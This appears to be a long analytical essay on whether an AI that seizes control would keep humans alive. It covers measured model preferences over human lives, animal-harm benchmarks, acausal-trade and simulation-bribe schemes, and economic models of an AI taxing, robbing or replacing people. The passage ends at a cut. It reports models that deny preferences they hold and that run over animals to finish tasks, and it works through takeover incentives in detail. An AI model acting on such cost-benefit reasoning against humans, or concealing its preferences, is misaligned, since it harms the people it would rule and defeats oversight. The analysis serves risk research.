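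Researchers can now measure how language models weigh human lives against other things. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders. They then fitted a bell curve to each outcome, with an average that represents the outcome's utility and a width that allows for inconsistent answers. The curves fitted the choices of larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

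To compare lives with other goods, the researchers varied the quantities and fitted the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of units of a good, and a and b differ from good to good. Two bundles are worth the same when their utilities are equal, which gives an exchange rate. By this method GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though if asked outright it may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

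The shape of the curve matters more here than the bias that drew attention to these results. An agent that added up such logarithmic utilities across all goods, with a fixed budget to spend, would give each good the share a/A, where A is the sum of all the a's. Taken literally, the curves describe an AI that gives humans a fixed share of whatever it owns. The curves can also be very flat. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gives utilities for one model in which saving two humans scores 2.27, saving sixty scores 2.91, and saving a single jellyfish scores about −1.9. Saving thirty times as many people therefore adds only 0.64, compared with a difference of about 4.2 between saving a jellyfish and saving two people.

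It would be rash to rely on this. People also tend to answer such questions as if sixty lives were only slightly better than two, and models learn from what people write. An AI may have learned the habit only as a way of answering questions, and may drop it when it makes actual plans.

The exchange rates also depend on the task the model is given. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices while asking them to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models ranked the outcomes in broadly the same order across tasks, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. This is a serious problem for estimating whether a model values one Japanese person as much as ten Americans or as much as four. It matters less for Christiano's argument, which would hold even if the rates were off by a factor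 of a hundred. The more worrying possibility is that a model has no settled values, only different ones for different tasks.

Stated preferences may not predict behaviour either. The largest models Mazeika tested picked their highest-utility option in open-ended questions a little over 60% of the time. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) went further and had twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. The models had similar preferences, and many of these were hard to explain by what developers had trained for. That supports Christiano's view that training produces stray preferences, although the preferences in this study were about work, not people.

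The closest experiment to the situation of a spared humanity is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine models brought in a corn harvest on a simulated farm. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it with no penalty or go around it, which usually used about 1% of a full tank of fuel. Fuel never ran out, and the best harvester, GPT-5.6 Terra, killed only three animals. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

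Five of the six reasoning models killed animals in under 6% of encounters when the instructions included a line saying that the crew's morality counted. Without that line, all six killed animals in more than 84% of encounters. About 22% of detours were free, which suggests that the models ran over some animals even when sparing them was free. Even with the moral instruction, adding four bullet points about how the tractor worked raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate from 4% to 39%.

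This is evidence that training on human text doesn't automatically produce kindness to weak creatures. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports a similar result. Nine of ten leading models, acting as booking agents, chose animal-friendly options less often than chance, because the harmful option was the closest match to the customer's request. The task outweighed any concern they had for the animals. But the two tests rank models differently. Of the four models in both, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best as a travel agent and worst in the farm test, so neither test measures a model's overall kindness.

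How a model treats animals is also poor evidence of how it would treat people. Models learn from a culture that eats animals and forbids murder, and developers train them much more to protect humans than to protect animals. A model that runs over a simulated opossum might go to great lengths to avoid running over a child.

Extrapolating to an AI that could take over the world is even harder, because a single choice may be weak evidence of whether an AI would complete a long plan. The commenter who discussed peaches imagines a model that is more likely to pick an option the more it cares about that option. If the model has a 10% chance of choosing to preserve Earth, and its plan requires it to make that choice independently at each of ten steps, its chance of completing the plan is one in ten billion.

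The AIs in these experiments are also ones that developers chose to release. If a misaligned AI takes over, its concern for people won't have been strong enough to stop it from doing so. It could easily still have a billionth part of kindness, which is too weak to prevent a takeover. No current experiment can detect concern that small. Sparing an animal in *HarvestBench* required a share of the model's resources about ten million times larger than the billionth on which Christiano's argument depends.

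## Whether others would pay an AI to spare humans

An AI that cares nothing for people might still keep them alive if someone else rewarded it for doing so. After a takeover, the AI could take anything that anyone on Earth owned, so the reward would have to come from elsewhere. The possible sources are aliens the AI meets as it spreads through space, civilisations it never meets but can reason about, and, if the AI's world is a simulation, whoever is running it.

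### A sale to aliens

Of the possible trades, selling humans to aliens depends least on philosophical assumptions. An AI could scan everyone's brain, keep the scans, and offer them to any alien civilisation that wanted humans to exist. Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to kill everybody, but a commenter on his essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* quotes him mentioning the possibility of people "being stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". Another commenter there compares humanity to an inherited art object. Storing it uses space worth perhaps a dollar a year, and there is a small chance that a collector will one day pay far more for it.

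The AI would lose about a trillionth of its long-run resources by scanning everyone. If it thought it had a 1% chance of ever finding a buyer for the scans, it would want at least a hundred times that loss in return, or about one and a half galaxies. A civilisation with billions of galaxies might hardly notice giving up that much, even though it sounds like an absurd amount for eight billion brain scans.

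Any buyers are also far away. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, since closer ones would already have conquered Earth. An AI can easily store scans of people until it meets them. But it has no commercial reason to run the scans in the meantime or to keep the bodies, so the prospect of a sale mostly protects people as stored data.

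The commenter with the art object thinks the AI would also want to protect its reputation, because other superintelligences might hesitate to deal with one that had wiped out its makers. Someone replied that killing them would only be defecting against a *cooperate-bot*, a player who cooperates whatever the other side does. Humans who build an AI without being able to tell how it will behave are in roughly that position. Exploiting them would be weak evidence of how the AI would treat a partner who could see a betrayal coming, although a civilisation that feared looking equally naive might still be wary.

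### Payment from a world where humans won

*Acausal trade* is cooperation between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other would do. Humans in a world where AI turned out well would give misaligned AIs something those AIs want, in exchange for AIs of that sort sparing the humans in worlds where they take control. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, worlds where AI turned out well exist as separate branches of reality, provided that this outcome was physically possible.

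Matolcsi turns this into a concrete scheme, building on proposals that go back to at least 2007.

1. Humans in a winning world control a large part of the universe. They spend a sliver of it simulating societies that are about to build advanced AI, in enough detail to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
2. When a misaligned AI takes over inside a simulation, the humans watch it. To pass, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, leave people unharmed, and rewrite its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it becomes clever enough to check whether its world is real.
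3. If the AI passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, they stop it, and the best it can hope for is a server to run on.
4. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell which situation it is in. It has read humans proposing such simulations, and it reasons that simulated takeovers may outnumber real ones. So it rewrites its code, spares the humans, and sets off to conquer the universe. By the time it is confident that its world was real all along, the commitment is in place.

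The AI gives up a planet in the worlds where it wins and gets more than a planet in the worlds where humans win, so nobody cheats it, despite what the title suggests.

The scheme could itself harm people, because a convincing simulation of a takeover seems to need people living through it. Matolcsi would prefer these people to be actors or to have no experiences. Failing that, he wants them to get an afterlife good enough that they are glad they existed.

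### What the AI would have to believe

Let p be the probability the AI gives to being in a rewarding simulation, R the reward, and c what it loses by sparing humans if its world is real. Sparing them is the better bet if

pR > (1 − p)c

When p is small, this is nearly the same as pR > c. With a reward of ten planets and a loss of one, the AI spares people if p is above 1/11, or about 9%.

Matolcsi acknowledges that a planet is too small a reward, because the AI's largest loss from sparing humans would probably come from delay. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the reachable universe. Matolcsi thinks enough people would contribute to raise a reward of one part in ten million of it. The AI would then spare humans as long as p was above about 1 in 6,000. If the reward were a thousandth of the reachable universe, p would only have to be above about 1 in 60 million.

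Running more simulations would raise p, but it would not give the AI more reason to spare humans, because the winners would have to split the reward between the simulations. Suppose humans win in a fraction q of worlds, set aside a share F of their resources, and divide it between N simulations. The AI's expected gain from sparing people is then proportional to qN × F/N = qF, which does not depend on N, and its expected loss is proportional to (1 − q)c. For such an AI, a million simulations that offer ten planets each have the same value as one that offers ten million planets.

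The winners therefore have to pay more than c(1 − q)/q. This assumes that the AI values resources equally in every world and that the winners' universe is as big as the AI's.

| Share of worlds where humans win | Payment for a month's delay | Payment for a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 1 part in 7 billion | 1 part in 560 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1 part in 5,000 |
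| 1 in a billion | 1 part in 60 | One fifth |
| 1 in a trillion | More than they have | More than they have |

Matolcsi agrees that the number of simulations makes no difference to an ideal reasoner, but he wants to run many anyway because the first AI to take over may not be an ideal reasoner. Some very politically shrewd people would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI might be like them. Soares replies that a plan that needs the AI to be silly in one particular way is no easier than one that needs it to be aligned.

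### How many worlds humans win

Soares argued against trades like this before Matolcsi wrote. He argues mainly that a sophisticated decision theory doesn't make an AI generous. An AI that wants paperclips will cooperate only when it expects more paperclips as a result. Humans can't get half the universe by promising simulated AIs less than half, and they can't compensate an AI with what it has just given them. He also sees no particular reason for anyone running a simulation to reward kindness to humans.

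Matolcsi accepts most of this. He proposes that the AI leave humans one planet, and that humans give it more than one in return in worlds where they won without its help. He also thinks humanity's descendants are among the most obvious candidates to simulate this moment in history.

In later comments, Soares disputed how much the surviving humans could offer. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance may only be unsure about an outcome that is already determined, so it doesn't follow that humans win in 20% of the branches that start from today. If victory would take 75 lucky quantum events, each as likely as a coin toss, humans win in about one branch in 4 × 10²². Even by offering everything they owned, the survivors couldn't secure a single star for the humans in the losing branches. Sparing humans would lose the AI more than a star, since even a month's delay puts about a quarter of a galaxy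 out of reach. With a loss that large, the deal fails once victory requires about 36 such events.

Matolcsi answers that human civilisations that split off from ours 200 years ago could also pay, and that some of them may have handled AI much better. Soares grants that earlier branches have better odds of surviving AI, but they also have far more doomed branches to rescue and less attachment to any of them. The people most like us would care most, and nearly all of them would be dead too. Matolcsi thinks that only the ratio of winning worlds to losing ones matters, which is right if people in the winning worlds are willing to rescue everyone in the losing ones.

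Greenblatt made an argument about Soares himself. Quantum accidents affect which people are born. If one researcher's career lowers the chance of a takeover by even one in ten billion, then a few such accidents a generation ago would change the odds by far more than 75 coin tosses allow. Soares agreed that such accidents matter over decades, but still guessed that if Earth is doomed now, saving it would take more than 75 lucky events. Greenblatt's argument seems strong against the extreme figure, but odds of one in ten billion would still be ruinous, because the winners would have to hand over a sixth of everything to cover a month's delay.

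### Whether the winners would pay

The winners might also prefer to use their resources for something else. Matolcsi wants to commit now because he expects to feel differently later. A million years after a happy outcome, with all his friends safe, he may think it a waste to give up ten planets for the sake of one in another world. A critic compared this to a child who vows to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult would probably honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the fortune that way. He eventually made a weaker promise to argue for the scheme and help fund it if no serious new objection appears.

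The promise doesn't have to be reliable. If the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the winners will keep it, they only need to offer twice as much. The promise also doesn't require many people to take part. If everyone alive today got an equal share of the universe, 80 people would together own a hundred-millionth of it.

Even generous people might prefer to help in ways that take fewer resources than paying the AI. Soares suggests that distant sympathisers might skip the AI and run "rescue simulations", recreating the dead civilisation on their own territory. Anyone who thinks a copy is as good as the original would probably do that. Only people who, like Matolcsi, care about what happens in the losing world itself would pay the AI.

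A victorious AI could also run simulations designed to reassure its earlier self that ignoring humans is safe. One commenter concludes that simulations can secure humans at most a share of resources proportional to humans' chance of winning. Greenblatt replies that this is plenty, because a hundred-millionth of the expected resources should be enough to keep people from being killed.

### Rival bidders

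Bidders may differ on whether they would pay an AI to leave humans free or just to preserve them. Matolcsi would pay specifically for freedom. He offers the full ten planets if the AI leaves people alone, with deductions for anyone it kills, but only two if it destroys their bodies and runs them as uploads.

A critic of Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagines what different aliens might want for humanity. Aliens who are merely curious about us might want a pristine copy in storage. Others might care about humanity but think a few million years on a reservation would stunt it, or might want a pleasant zoo "optimized for some other stuff". The critic suspects that advanced civilisations would respect our agency more like we respect a tree's than a dog's.

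A bidder who wants humans to live freely also has to make up for the greater resources this uses. Suppose one party offers the AI the equivalent of two billionths of its resources to let people live freely on a preserved Earth, which uses one billionth. Another offers one and a half billionths for exclusive rights to stored scans of people, which use about a trillionth. The AI gains one billionth from the first offer and nearly one and a half billionths from the second, so it accepts the second even though the bid is lower.

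If the buyer didn't demand exclusivity, the AI could accept both offers. It could leave people on Earth and sell copies of them to anyone who asked, provided that scanning didn't destroy the brain. The originals would be free, while some of their copies would live in zoos. This weakens the objection as an argument that humans would die, but the copies would also be people, and their welfare would depend on their buyers.

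When the AI has to decide, it probably won't know who is out there or what they would pay, which favours storing scans. The critic points out that scans keep the most options open. An AI can rebuild a solar system later for a customer who wants one, and would lose only the customers who insist that the original be left intact. Greenblatt thinks that AIs could plausibly work out such trades before their industry killed anyone, but he concedes in a comment on Matolcsi's post that their predictions may be poor during the takeover, when they would give up the most by sparing people.

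Greenblatt would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted something that humans consider about as bad as death. He expects much of the demand to come from parties who want to satisfy people's actual preferences, and some may pay just to prevent cruel treatment. But a buyer who wants humans to suffer is also possible. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay complains that people who talk about AIs keeping us alive rarely also mention outcomes worse than death.

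Soares reached a similar conclusion. He had argued that the winners couldn't tell which doomed civilisations had really existed, but withdrew the objection after Matolcsi proposed a bet on it. He now thinks the scheme amounts to the AI selling us to aliens. Some aliens might buy us because they are kind or to honour a bargain, but many others could bid too. He still thinks oblivion is most likely, and he expects any future we did get to be weird rather than nice.

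### Estimates

Greenblatt estimates about a 75% chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive, provided that the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that both conditions hold would put the overall chance at about 37%, before counting any cases where trade works without them.

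Greenblatt's critic doubts that trade has even a 10% chance of letting people straightforwardly survive, and would say less than 1% if not for the possibility of having misunderstood the whole subject. Their estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The critic considers being stored, or uploaded without consent, close to death. Greenblatt's 75% is about the AI's incentive to keep humans alive, and he says that counting forced uploads as deaths would hardly change his numbers, because keeping the bodies alive takes so few extra resources.

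Greenblatt expects that an AI would have some motive to spare us, and he attributes roughly 60% of that expectation to trade and 40% to the AI's own care for us. He accepts that the two are correlated. If humans turned out, on reflection, not to care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence both that the winners won't pay and that an AI trained on human behaviour won't be kind.

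## Whether an AI would gain from trading with or taxing humans

An AI that doesn't care about people, and expects nobody else to pay it to keep them alive, might still do so because they produce something it wants. Conquerors have often preferred taxing people to killing them. Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies this logic to AI in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (revised June 2026), arguing that a misaligned superintelligence would usually stop short of taking everything, even if it gave human welfare no weight.

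### Four cases

Thompson imagines an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. He starts with humans strong enough to punish the AI, then takes away their advantages one at a time.

When humans can punish theft, the AI chooses between buying zinc and stealing it. If it steals, humans decide whether to respond, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. They will do so only if punishing the AI would harm them less than tolerating the theft. In that case, the AI expects to lose by stealing, so it pays the market price, which is the best outcome for humans. Otherwise, it steals and they lose the zinc. An AI in this position hasn't taken over, so the case is mainly a baseline for the others.

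Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI but that several equally strong AIs each rule their own territory, so people can move their production to a rival. An AI that takes everything gains a lot once and much less afterwards, because people leave. A patient AI will *skim* instead, taking little enough that people prefer to stay, so they lose part of their output every year. If the AI is impatient, people lose everything once and then flee to a rival, which skims them too. Competition limits these losses only if people can leave and the rival takes less. It could also endanger people if each AI is afraid to slow its growth for their sake.

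In the third case, a single AI rules everyone and no one can leave. It can still take everything people have, but they would then have little reason to keep producing. It may do better by taxing them, taking part of their output each year and leaving enough that they keep working. People get nothing in return for the tax. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting hold on a territory benefits when the territory produces more.

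Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. People know that it will steal any surplus, so they produce just enough for themselves. The AI can then ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they will produce later. If ignoring them is worth 30 to the AI and the zinc it could buy is worth 50, it pays in advance as long as it values later delivery at 60% or more of immediate delivery. People get the full benefit of trade if the AI pays in advance, and live at subsistence if it ignores them. By Thompson's payoffs, people paid in advance do better than people who are taxed, although he describes human welfare as getting worse from each case to the next.

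That last result holds only if the AI cannot force people to work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a forum essay, argues that someone who can force workers to produce, or take their resources, does not have to compensate them. An AI that could watch everyone could punish people for producing only what they needed.

Thompson treats slavery as a version of the third case. An AI that owned people would have reason to feed them, educate them and give them medical care when this raised their output, and no reason to torture them if torture lowered it. But this reasoning rules out cruelty only when it is unprofitable. If frightened people worked harder, the AI would gain by frightening them.

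### When taxing beats taking everything

Let S be what the AI gains by taking everything now, s what it gains in each later year from people who have little reason to produce, and T the yearly tax. The discount factor δ is the weight the AI gives next year's gains relative to this year's. Taxing people forever is worth

T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and taking everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI prefers to tax if

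T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI would get this year by taking everything instead of taxing, and the left-hand side is the resulting discounted drop in its takings next year.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 5, the condition becomes 95δ ≥ 60, so δ must be at least about 0.63. An AI with δ = 0.9 values taxation at 400 and taking everything at 145. Even an AI that valued next year's gains a third less than this year's would tax.

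Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could backfire, since an impatient AI with enough power would take everything at once. But Greenblatt pointed out that impatient AIs have less reason to take over.

Even a patient AI might also prefer to take resources sooner if it could reinvest them. If its industry grows by a fraction g each year, a tonne of zinc now is worth 1 + g tonnes next year, so the AI should use a discount factor of about 1/(1 + g). With the numbers above, it would take everything if its industry grew by more than about 58% a year. An industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Thompson's argument for taxation therefore seems to apply mainly after the AI's fastest growth is over.

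People would be better off if the AI limited how much it could take from them. Without a limit, it would leave them only what kept them productive. Thompson notes that human rulers have sometimes limited their own power in this way to encourage investment, and suggests that an AI might commit itself to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share.

### Whether human output would be worth having

If human output is worth almost nothing to the AI, then T is too, and the argument for taxation fails. Thompson deals with this mostly in a footnote. He argues that even if the AI were better than people at making zinc, it could use its computing power for something more valuable, such as interstellar engineering. Humans have less valuable alternatives, so the AI would gain by leaving the zinc to them.

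The argument that an AI would gain from trading with humans applies *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example. You need 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a cat video. It is far better at both, but it gives up four hamburgers for each video, while you give up only one. Suppose you make a video and swap it for two of the AI's hamburgers. You have used 10,000 joules instead of 20,000 to get two hamburgers, and the AI has used 10 joules instead of 20 to get a video.

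In the same example, trading with you saves the AI 10 joules, whereas robbing you would give it 10,000 joules, enough to make 500 cat videos.

Yudkowsky objects in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that comparative advantage doesn't imply that humans would produce more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence would. The usual arithmetic only shows how workers should divide up the work, assuming they all continue to exist. He says that when Europeans reached the Americas, the labour of the people living there wasn't necessarily more profitable than their land, so trading peacefully wasn't necessarily the more profitable choice.

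### Ants and horses

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, argues that we don't trade with ants because we can't tell them what we want, a problem an AI wouldn't have with us. The essay responds to people who doubt that AIs would trade with us, who often point out that we don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of work worth paying for, such as cleaning pipes, chasing away other insects and repairing things in places we can't reach, and we can't force them to do it. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which would cost around $3 as sugar. Grace guesses that for $5 a day they could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean, which is probably cheaper than paying a person to sweep it.

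The comparison with ants is less comforting when it comes to skills, because an AI may eventually do everything that we can, whereas we can't do everything that ants can. Grace accepts that we would then be less useful to the AI than talking ants would be to us, though she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while.

Even if people had no useful skills, an AI could gain from trading with them because they could agree not to resist it. It could offer them shelter in return, just as we could offer ants honey for leaving the house. Such an offer makes most sense while people can still do damage. Once they can't, the AI no longer gains anything by keeping its side, unless it cares about its promises or its reputation.

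Horses are a more worrying comparison, because people could direct them and found them useful. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, a forum essay, demand for horses survived several technologies that seemed likely to replace them. Canals let one horse pull about 50 times as much cargo, but the amount of cargo grew too. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, then created work for horses carrying people and goods to and from the stations. The number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Then engines became able to do almost everything a working horse could. The number of horses in the United States had fallen 70% from its peak by 1950, and 85% by 1960.

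Horses still had a comparative advantage. In the essay's example, a horse can plough one acre a day or move 5 ton-miles of freight, and a tractor can plough five acres or move 50 ton-miles. The horse gives up 5 ton-miles for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. A farmer with three acres to plough should let the horse do one of them, which frees the tractor to move another 10 ton-miles. But if the profit on those 10 ton-miles is less than the price of the horse's feed, the farmer does better without the horse. The price of hay fell by half between 1910 and 1930, but this helped only a little, and the number of horses kept falling.

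Farmers didn't kill most of these horses for meat, at least at first. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only about 6% of that number. Many farmers kept their old animals out of attachment after buying machines. So a little kindness protected some horses whose work no longer paid for their upkeep, but it didn't maintain the population.

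### Why a wage can be too low to live on

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do any job if it has enough computing power. Wages stay above zero because a person who does a job frees computing power for other uses. But no employer pays a worker more than a computer would cost for the same work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the model as a formal version of the question about ants.

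Restrepo also explains why humans can't count on being the only ones who do certain jobs. Some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. If only humans did this work, their fixed numbers would limit growth, so AIs end up doing it too.

Restrepo expects wages to be higher on average than before such AI existed, though their share of total income falls towards zero. He puts the computing power of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and cites an estimate that the economy's total could eventually reach 10⁵⁴. Even at the top of that range, eight billion brains would add less than one part in 10²⁶. The AI would lose far more than that by delaying its expansion to scan everyone's brain, so people's later work could never make up for the delay. Their early work might make up for it, if it sped up the expansion by more than the scanning delayed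 it.

A wage can also be positive and still too low to live on. A commenter on *What about the horses*, an essay that is optimistic about human wages, points out that the 100 watts a human body uses act as a biological minimum wage. If a machine could do somebody's job on 10 watts, no employer would pay that person more than 10 watts' worth. Feeding people on crops takes even more energy, because crops store only about 1% of the sunlight that falls on them. One person's food would require about 10,000 watts of sunlight, which ordinary solar panels could turn into about 2,000 watts of electricity. Any machine that did the person's work on less than 2,000 watts would make better use of the land.

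Land and energy matter because nobody can produce more of them simply by building more machines. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) finds that wages start to fall at an earlier stage of automation when its model includes a resource in fixed supply. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) suggests that wages may fall relative to the prices of housing, energy and food. It adds that expensive land might eventually lead machines to settle beyond Earth, which would relieve some of this pressure.

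*What about the horses* gives three reasons to expect people to do better than horses.

- AIs will probably be much better than us at some tasks and only slightly better at others, so there will be room to specialise. Engines, by contrast, beat horses by a similar margin at everything.
- People can use new technology to become more productive, and a horse can't drive a tractor.
- People own the AIs, and will spend much of the income on things that other people make.

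A takeover removes the last of these and lets the AI decide which tools people may use. The AI would have little reason to give them equipment that its own machines could use better. That leaves specialisation, but another commenter replies that a new human worker takes about 20 years and $300,000 to produce, while a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. If AIs are even slightly better value at some job, their owner can keep making more of them until no humans are left doing it.

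These arguments concern average workers under ordinary market conditions. An AI might still pay well for things only humans can supply, such as evidence about how humans think. But it would need very few people for that, and might prefer to study scans of them.

### Replacing people with machines

In Thompson's paper, the AI can trade with people, tax them, rob them or ignore them, but it can't use their land and energy for something else. The following extension, which is not in his paper, adds that option for a single AI ruling captive humans.

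Suppose the AI can remove people from their land and put machines there. The machines take K to build and yield R per year after their own upkeep. In the first year, the AI takes everything people have and pays for the machines, which leaves it with S − K. It then collects R every year. Replacing people is at least as good as taxing them if

S − K + δR/(1 − δ) ≥ T/(1 − δ)

which becomes

(1 − δ)(S − K) + δR ≥ T

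The left-hand side is a weighted average of the first year's result and the machines' later yield. As δ approaches 1, the first year's weight approaches zero and the AI compares only R with T. If R is larger, and building the machines makes the first year worse than a year of taxation, the AI replaces people when its patience is above some threshold.

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 5 as before, and K = 200 and R = 60, the condition becomes 160δ ≥ 140, so the AI replaces people if δ is at least 0.875. The table gives the total value of each choice at three levels of patience.

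| Discount factor δ | Take everything | Tax people | Replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 80 | −40 |
| 0.75 | 115 | 160 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 195 | 800 | 1,040 |

Patience now protects people only up to a point. An AI with δ below about 0.63 robs them, one between 0.63 and 0.875 taxes them, and one above 0.875 replaces them. More productive machines narrow the middle range, which disappears once R reaches about 122. Cheaper machines also narrow it. If K were below 60, the AI would gain more from replacing people than from taxing them even in the first year, so it would never choose to tax.

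An AI's patience might not protect humans. Sparing humanity takes a tiny share of an AI's resources only if the AI hardly discounts the future, and such an AI would replace human workers for even a very slight gain in yearly output.

R may well exceed T once the AI has capable robots. Human civilisation uses about 20 trillion watts, roughly one part in 9,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that covered a tenth of the planet with ordinary solar panels could generate well over a hundred times as much power. Before then, R could be close to zero, and people would be the only workforce available.

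An AI that replaced its human workers wouldn't necessarily kill them. It could move them elsewhere, or put its machines in the deserts and keep taxing people where they were. It would have to choose between R and T only when people occupied something the machines could use. Even then, the yearly gain from replacing people on one planet would be trivial for an AI with billions of stars, so it might spare them if it cared about them slightly, if others paid it to, or if it followed a convention of respecting property. Taxing the people it spared would reduce what it gave up from R to R − T, or by 1% if R is a hundred times T.

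Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them through pollution or other side effects. He suggests that humans might bribe it to stop, and that greater harm would give them more reason to find the money. They would be willing to pay, but it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that had no use for anything they produced.

### AIs that depend on humans for repairs

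People would have more bargaining power if AIs couldn't recover from disasters without them. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, November 2026) models this situation mathematically. In its model, families of AIs copy themselves and compete for resources. Copies in the same family share software and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. Humans then decide which ones to restore.

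Each AI can spend some of its resources on helping humans, or spend everything on copying itself. Helping slows the growth of an AI's family of copies in normal times. But if humans restore only the AIs that helped them, a family with no helpers could disappear at the first serious failure. Natural selection can therefore favour families in which some copies help, even if none of the AIs plans this or cares about people.

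Suppose humans can tell perfectly which AIs have helped, and reward them only by restoring them. Let p be the chance of a shared failure in each cycle of training and use, and let a/h be the AIs' own capacity to recover relative to the capacity that humans provide. The share of AIs that help is then

p/c − (1 − p)(a/h)

or zero if this is negative. With a 2% chance of failure and 10% of resources spent on helping, AIs that can't repair themselves at all end up with 20% of copies helping. If their own capacity is a tenth of what humans provide, the share falls to about 10%. Once it reaches about a fifth, none of them help. The protection therefore disappears long before the AIs can manage entirely without people.

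Humans also have to judge AIs accurately. With the same numbers, and if AIs can't repair themselves, helping dies out unless at least about 86% of human decisions on whether to restore an AI are correct.

Lo and Zhao describe several ways the arrangement could break down. AIs might invest in their own repair systems, and once this gives them more protection than helping does for the same resources, selection switches abruptly from favoring helping to favoring self-repair. Even without better technology, a growing AI population could outnumber its human repairers, leaving less help for each AI. People might also stop checking which AIs deserve restoring, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it whether or not they take part.

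Some help from AIs may not be enough to keep humans alive. In the model, helpful AIs increase human population growth and selfish ones reduce it, and both effects get larger as the number of AIs rises. If AIs can grow quickly without human repairs, humans die out when the share of helpful AIs stays too low. The outcome can depend on luck. In 52% of one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures happened, helpfulness reached the level needed for lasting human population growth within ten human generations.

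In the model, AIs that can't recover at all without humans never drive humans to extinction. As the human population shrinks, each failure destroys more of the AIs, which reduces the harm they do and gives humans a chance to recover. This is the strongest protection in the model, but it requires that the AIs can't repair themselves at all.

Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the AIs they model don't plan ahead. An AI capable of taking over the world would notice that it depended on human repair crews. If it took over before it could run power stations and chip factories by itself, it would need to keep at least some people alive and working. It would also have strong reason to start building robots to do their jobs early on.

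## Whether AIs would respect human property as a convention

When AIs can do all the work, people will have little to offer except what they already own. Retired people today are in a similar position. Most produce nothing that younger people need, and they couldn't defend their savings by force, yet hardly anyone proposes robbing them. The economist Robin Hanson hopes that AIs would leave human property alone for similar reasons, even if they didn't care about its owners.

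In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares future robots to the people of a country you are thinking of moving to. You would care much more about whether they obeyed the law than whether they shared your values. While robots are only somewhat more capable than people, they would make good trading partners. Once they are vastly more capable, people will have few skills to sell, and the choice becomes more like picking a country to retire in. Hanson thinks people could then live comfortably on what they own for a long time, provided the robots keep the peace with people using the same law they use among themselves.

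### The fear of being next

Hanson's post doesn't explain why powerful robots wouldn't change the law to leave people out. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, an essay responding to his claim, offers an explanation by treating law as a commitment by a very large group to take the victim's side whenever someone strong tries to dominate someone weak. Breaking this commitment is hard because anyone who wants to rob a minority has to recruit a majority, and anyone they approach might report them.

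Even if a robbery succeeded, the robbers would then belong to a smaller group with a precedent for robbing its weakest members, which would make the next robbery easier to organise. Members who might be the weakest next time therefore have a reason to refuse to join in. That reason doesn't depend on kindness, so it could apply to AIs that have none.

Guive Assadi makes the same argument about superhuman AIs in *The case for AI property rights*. If a coalition of them robbed humans, each would wonder whether it would be robbed next. Even an AI that kept its property would suffer, because the others would stop working and investing if they expected to lose the proceeds. AIs also go out of date, so even a powerful one might expect to be weak compared with later models.

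### When robbing people pays

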